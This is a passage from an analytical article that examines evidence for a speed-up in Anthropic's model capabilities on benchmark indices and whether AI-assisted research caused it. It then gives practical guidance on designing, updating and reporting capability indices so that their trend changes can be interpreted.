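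The comparison is rough because each slope is based on two models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's value from the early edition, 142.5, the growth rate up to Claude Fable 5 would have almost tripled after the break. The exact ratio is uncertain, but Anthropic's line bends upwards with either value.

GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 3 points in the autumn of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0 by November, according to Epoch AI's data from that winter. Anthropic trailed on these tests, as METR's first reading requires, but the scores alone are not enough to determine whether its competitors' lead reflected ability or tuning.

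The public record also rose unevenly in 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 162.5 in the September edition, so the frontier had risen by 15 points a year since GPT-5. By November the record was 174, a gain of 11.5 points in about five months. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year would have added about 6 in that time. Re-estimation between editions may account for some of the gain, and one strong autumn is not enough to establish a faster trend for the industry.

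### Could the index have produced the bend?

The tests that Anthropic tracks may favour the skills in which its models improved most. METR warns that the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and may therefore overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's main defence is that it refitted the index without some of the benchmarks. For its error bars, it did this 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the tests. It also ran checks that left out whole families of benchmarks. These are more relevant to the mix of skills, and the size of the bend could be expected to vary most in them.

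The bend could come from tuning to internal tests, since Anthropic's researchers see the results regularly and may favour changes that raise the scores. Constant tuning would have raised the earlier slope too, so tuning would bend the line only if it had increased after October 2025. Claude models also show a similar bend on the public index, which makes tuning to internal tests less likely to be the main cause. Training aimed at the kinds of task found in both the internal and public tests, such as programming problems with automatic checks, remains a possible cause.

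The newest scores are uncertain because there are few hard tests. As with Epoch AI's index, misjudging a test's difficulty can make the leading models look too strong, and errors in its answer key can make them look too weak. The shortage of hard tests had not eased by late November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

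Several models above the old trend are better evidence of a bend than one, but an error in the estimated difficulty of tests they all took would affect all of their scores.

Scheme, a publication that Globaia cites, argues that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as continuing acceleration does. If a single larger training run caused the jump, Scheme puts the real speed-up at 1.2 to 1.5. The index would correctly show such a jump, because the models themselves would have changed, but extending the steeper line into the future would be a mistake.

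The published slopes suggest that Mythos Preview cannot account for the whole bend. After a year of growth at 29 points instead of 15, the frontier is 14 points above the old trend. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend in April, about halfway through the year, so more than half of the excess came later. A second jump could have caused the later excess, since Anthropic trained several new models in the summer and autumn. This split is approximate because the calculation mixes two fits of the index.

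METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes an unusually large training run a less likely explanation, although a company can put more of a steadily growing supply of compute into one model. The redactions prevent outsiders from checking how Anthropic divided its compute between models.

These explanations cast more doubt on the size of the bend than on its existence. Anthropic's internal index, METR's wider set of models and the public scores all show Claude models improving faster after the autumn of 2025. These three sources are far from independent, because they share many tests and the same statistical method. A ratio near 2 is a reasonable central estimate for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, but the figures for all developers are lower.

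### Whether AI caused the faster pace

In April Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace of progress:

- The researchers involved told the company that they had made the important advances without significant help from AI.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview could reflect only the help of earlier, weaker models.
- Higher productivity on individual tasks does not speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale.
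- Staff had credited Mythos Preview with several major discoveries, and its contributions turned out to be smaller or different when the company investigated.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic withheld the details of the advances, so readers cannot check its account. The second reason was sound in April but is weaker now, because Mythos Preview could have helped develop later models.

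Anthropic's staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would have been without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is very unlikely that AI was worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast. METR had already criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

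By October, staff put the figure at about 12 for the latest internal model. According to Infobae, METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, ten times the gain it had observed. If, as a rough approximation, progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent is ln 2 / ln 40, or 0.19. The fourfold gain observed in April would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.3, and the 12-fold gain self-reported in October by a factor of 1.6. The October figure would imply a substantial effect, even on assumptions that Anthropic used to argue for a small one. If the true October gain was sixfold, the factor would be 1.4.

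METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, with substantial uncertainty. It also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, since AI's share could have grown between April and October.

In response to METR's report, nostalgebraist proposed a simpler rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a discussion thread started that year and still in use. On the public index, OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the later bend may simply be the effect of large-scale training in reasoning, which appeared at Anthropic a year after OpenAI. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with the first acceleration, because they were not yet good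 enough.

The public scores in the table fit this account, and so does the steady slope after the break. If AI's help grew month by month, the line should have steepened further, unless other causes faded at the same time. For example, if AI supplied 3 of the 14 extra points a year at first and 11 by the end, the contribution from other causes must have fallen from 11 to 3. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of a METR text, does report signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. With so few models, a line that steepens gradually is hard to tell from a straight one.

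The late-arrival account also has a gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had an extended reasoning mode before October 2025, so the account works only if the scale or quality of reasoning training changed. Anthropic's internal data might show such a change, but the company redacted the evidence on what drove the speed-up. METR saw more of that evidence than any other outsider and still favours AI as the main cause. Its judgement deserves some weight, but the published figures are not enough to establish that conclusion.

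The cause also affects whether Anthropic has reached its policy threshold. According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combined METR's doubling with its 80% share for AI and concluded that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Assuming the causes multiply each other gives the same result, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. With the 1.4 for all developers' models, the same calculation gives 1.3. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, nevertheless interprets Anthropic's policy to mean that the company has already crossed the threshold.

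In a separate review of the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions by saying that revealing the causes could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

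## Maintaining an index so that its bends can be read

An index's publisher can choose tests and keep records that let readers tell a change in the models from a change in the index, though it can't stop benchmarks from saturating. Most of its choices involve a tradeoff between keeping the series stable and keeping it up to date.

### How far apart to space the benchmarks

Epoch AI points out that models now pass quickly through the range in which a benchmark can compare them. Scores on a harder benchmark therefore have to start rising before the current benchmark saturates. The next table assumes that capability grows steadily and that an index averages a long series of equally steep benchmarks, evenly spaced in difficulty.

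| Best model's score on the next benchmark when it scores 50% on the current one | Fastest growth of the index compared with its slowest |
|---|---|
| 12% | Less than 1% faster |
| 5% | 8% faster |
| 2% | 33% faster |
| 0.2% | 2.8 times as fast |

A reasonable target is a score of 5% to 12% on the next benchmark. For benchmarks as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 12% means a gap of 9.5 points on Epoch AI's scale. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the publisher then needs a new benchmark about every eight months. Doubling the gap halves the number of benchmarks to build and run, but the index then speeds up and slows down even when the frontier rises steadily.

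The publisher should also include tests of varying difficulty for each skill. If all the hardest tests are in mathematics, the index gradually becomes a measure of mathematics as the other tests saturate.

### When to replace a benchmark

The simplest rule is to replace a benchmark when scores on it reach a set threshold. On a logistic curve, a benchmark at 90% of its usable range is 36% as sensitive as at its midpoint, and at 95% it is 19% as sensitive. Replacing it much earlier discards a test that still works and adds a break between versions of the index.

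The same score threshold gives much more warning on some benchmarks than on others. With ARC-AGI's steepness and growth of 14 points a year, the best score rises from 50% to 90% in about nine months and reaches 97% five months later. With WeirdML's steepness, the rise from 50% to 90% takes about two years. A publisher that replaces steep benchmarks at 90% should therefore start preparing the replacement when the best score is near 50%.

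Another possible trigger is that the leading models can no longer be separated statistically. Akhtar and colleagues treat them as indistinguishable if the gap between the first and fifth is less than 1.96 standard errors. This criterion accounts for benchmark size. With the usual standard error and scores near 95%, two models must differ by about 6 percentage points on a benchmark of 100 questions, but by only about 2 on one of 1,000. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), another collection of benchmarks, limits each component to 1,000 questions, which reduces costs but also limits how small a difference it can detect.

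A test can also stop separating models when their scores stall well below the ceiling, so the publisher should check the answer keys before removing it. The publisher can avoid most mistaken removals by removing a test only when scores are near the ceiling and the test no longer separates models.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting rules for revising and retiring a benchmark while designing it. Published rules also make it harder to favour a model, even unintentionally, by changing the basket after seeing the model's results.

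An index with a fitted scale can keep saturated benchmarks, as Epoch AI does with GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, so its publisher mainly needs a rule for when to add harder ones.

### Using transcripts to keep a full benchmark

A saturated benchmark may still contain useful information in its transcripts, the records of how each model reached its answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, from October 2026, tested this by simulating saturation with existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

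A question counted as saturated once the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. The researchers predicted newer models' capability using only their correct answers to saturated questions, and used the harder questions to measure their true capability. The table gives the average squared error of these predictions for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

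| Method | What it uses | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The average capability of the earlier models | 1.37 |
| Transcript features | Length, writing style and similar properties | 0.86 |
| Transcript embeddings | A numerical representation of the text | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | An AI judge's score for one transcript | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | An AI judge's comparison of two transcripts | 0.26 |

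Pairwise judging's 5.3-fold improvement on the baseline is in squared error, which makes the gain look larger than it is. The typical error fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.2 capability units to 0.5. The baseline was also easy to beat, because new models are usually stronger than the average of their predecessors. A forecast that extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

By subject, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Hiding the models' reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science, and many developers don't release that reasoning. In a separate coding test, however, pairwise judging without the reasoning still beat the baseline for all six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

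Pairwise judging severely underrated the first reasoning models in mathematics. In early 2025, its squared error was 0.24 for three models without extended reasoning and 6.20 for five with it, all of which it placed 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Removing the reasoning text from those five models' transcripts reduced the error for them only to 3.37. An index that used these estimates would have missed much of a real jump in mathematical ability.

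Transcript judging could therefore keep a coding or cybersecurity component useful for a few months while the publisher prepares a harder test. The publisher should report the estimates separately from the main index, with wide intervals. Calibrating them requires earlier models of known capability, so the publisher still needs some unsaturated tests. A new judge model could also shift the estimates, so it would have to count as a version change.

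### Replacing one benchmark or the whole basket

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked openly available models by their average score on several benchmarks. In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all of those benchmarks at once. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons: models had reached baseline human performance on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, some newer models had apparently trained on benchmark questions or similar material, and some tests contained errors. The new version used six harder tests, on which the leading model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, averaged 43.

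Replacing every component at once solves several problems together and makes the break obvious. The main drawback is that no component continues across the change, so any comparison of growth before and after depends entirely on models scored on both versions. Hugging Face had evaluated more than 7,500 models on the old version of its Open LLM Leaderboard and began the new one with a hand-picked group. It described the ranks of five of the old top ten as relatively stable.

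The relaunch also showed how old grading errors can distort a link. Some models, mostly from the developer 01-ai, had scored zero on GSM8K because of the test's output format but did well on the new mathematics test. Including them in a link would make a grading correction look like a difference between the tests.

If a publisher replaces one benchmark at a time, the others stay in the index throughout, so readers can use them to check whether growth has changed. The publisher can also calculate exactly how much the replacement moved each model's total. But frequent small changes leave few long periods with the same set of benchmarks, as Artificial Analysis's updates in September 2026 did, and small errors in the same direction add up.

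A sensible compromise is to change the index on announced dates, leave at least half the weight untouched, and run both the old and new versions on every new leading model for about six months. Running both costs more, but it provides scores on both versions for models above the old frontier, where linking the versions is least reliable.

### Rescoring older models

A change in grading should apply to every model. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced a faulty checker for mathematics answers and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since the leaderboard's relaunch. The average mathematics score rose by 4.66 points, which adds about 0.8 points to an equally weighted average of six tests.

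The effect on some models was much larger. DeepSeek models' mathematics scores almost tripled, because the old checker could not parse answers in the notation they normally used. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking. If Hugging Face had applied the new checker only to later models, the leaderboard would have shown a sudden improvement that had not happened.

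Adding a new test is more expensive. The Decoder reported that running two leading models on version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's index cost $988 and $2,322. At those prices, rescoring the seventeen record-setting models in Epoch AI's original analysis of the 2024 acceleration would cost roughly $17,000 to $39,000. Rescoring hundreds of models would be expensive, so maintainers have good reason to be selective, but the record-setting models define the trend and should be rescored first. Some weaker models from several developers should follow, since a link based only on leading models may not suit the rest.

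A publisher cannot rescore a model once its developer withdraws it. The best precaution is to run candidate tests while the model is still available, even if they may not enter the index until later. Openly available models are useful as permanent overlap models because the publisher can keep a copy, though they may be weaker than frontier models. For a model that has already been withdrawn, the publisher can link its old total to the new scale, but should mark the result as an estimate and show its error. A fitted scale avoids most of this problem because it can keep using the model's old results.

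### Averaging raw scores or log-odds

A publisher can reduce flattening by averaging the log-odds of the component scores instead of the scores themselves:

*L* = Σ *w*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ))

As before, *w*ᵢ is a component's weight and *p*ᵢ is the share of its usable range that the model has covered. The publisher therefore has to correct each score for chance before calculating *p*ᵢ. On a test with four options per question, a score of 40% covers only 20% of the range above chance, so its log-odds are −1.39 instead of −0.41.

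Hugging Face's relaunch included a simpler form of this correction. It rescaled every benchmark so that chance became 0 and the maximum became 100, then took a plain average. In its example, model A scores 0% on an open-answer test and 52% on a test with two options, while model B scores 10% and 40%. Model A leads by 26 to 25 on the raw average. After rescaling, with scores below chance counted as zero, model B leads by 5 to 2. The correction also changes the weights, because each raw point on a four-option test counts a third more.

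In the earlier example with five invented benchmarks, the average of the raw scores flattens, but the average of their log-odds rises by exactly 2 units every year, in line with the models' capability.

The result is much less tidy with real tests. On a test of 500 questions, going from two mistakes to one raises the log-odds by 0.70, while one more correct answer near the midpoint adds only 0.008. If the test has a weight of 20%, avoiding that one mistake raises the index as much as about three and a half weeks of progress does in the five-benchmark example.

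A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the publisher also needs a cap, which can make the index flatten again. If the publisher treats scores above 98% as 98% and scores below 2% as 2%, yearly growth in the five-benchmark example halves between the fourth and sixth years, as it does with raw scores. Answer-key errors have a similar effect if the publisher does not know the true ceiling.

Log-odds also give steep benchmarks more influence. With equal weights, ARC-AGI would contribute about 2.6 times as much growth as WeirdML. An improvement from 98% to 99% would count as much as one from 50% to 67%, which may not match what users care about.

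For a weighted-average index, the plain average makes a better main figure than log-odds because it is easier to understand and less sensitive to noise. Log-odds are more useful for checking individual components that score between about 10% and 90%. A publisher that wants a single number for capability is better off fitting the curves, because a fitted scale gives less influence to scores near 0% or 100%.

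### Freezing or re-estimating published values

*Encoder vs Decoder* (2024), a comparison of language models on multilingual tasks, proposes that adding a new model should barely change the other models' aggregate scores. Freezing published values prevents any change and keeps old citations accurate, but it also preserves errors and can leave models measured by different methods on the same chart.

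Re-estimating old scores corrects errors but can also bend the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress. If METR had frozen the old values and used the corrected method only for later models, the chart would have shown a false slowdown. METR also warns that its results depend more on modelling choices as its tasks saturate.

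The best policy is to re-estimate the current series and keep a dated copy of every earlier edition. Readers can then use the best available values and see how much of a bend came from revisions.

### What to publish

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is a good example of how to report a version change. METR published the data for both versions and put their estimates side by side. Measured from 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones. The old estimate's interval, 129 to 211 days, included the new value. Over the full series since 2019, the estimate barely changed between versions.

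Readers can still mistake such an update for news about the models. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* called the faster estimates the most relevant part of the release. The two doubling times in METR's comparison from 2023 correspond to growth of about 4.6 and 6.9 times a year, so the change of tasks probably explains part of the apparent acceleration.

Old data should remain available even if the index ends. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced the Open LLM Leaderboard's retirement on Hugging Face's site, a month after the company corrected the leaderboard's mathematics scores. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still holds the first version's results, so outsiders can look for models scored under both versions and use them to calculate their own links between the two.

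A publisher should release at least the following:

- each model's score on every component, with the test date, grader and reasoning setting
- old and new totals for overlap models of different strengths and from different developers
- a dated copy of each edition, with a record of every change and its effect on the leading models
- results for each question, identified by number if the question is private, so that others can remove saturated or faulty ones
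- uncertainty for the slope and for any link between versions, as well as for individual scores

Akhtar and colleagues also recommend reporting the spread of scores among the leading models. A narrowing spread can indicate saturation before the index visibly flattens.

### A checklist for reading an index chart

- **Version:** Check that every point uses the same basket, graders and scale. If the publisher has converted some scores, look for the conversion error.
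- **Dates:** Compare the bend's full range of possible dates with the publisher's change log.
- **Headroom:** Find the best score and realistic ceiling for each component. Expect a weighted average to flatten if much of its weight is above 90% of the usable range.
- **Components:** See whether tests with headroom also change pace, using log-odds above chance.
- **Editions:** Look for the same bend in an earlier edition of the index.
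- **Models:** Count the models after the bend, and check whether their developers, dates and reasoning settings match those before it.
- **Uncertainty:** Treat a bend as unproven if the interval for its slope ratio includes 1.
- **Other evidence:** Compare the index with one that uses different tests, and check how many benchmarks the two share.
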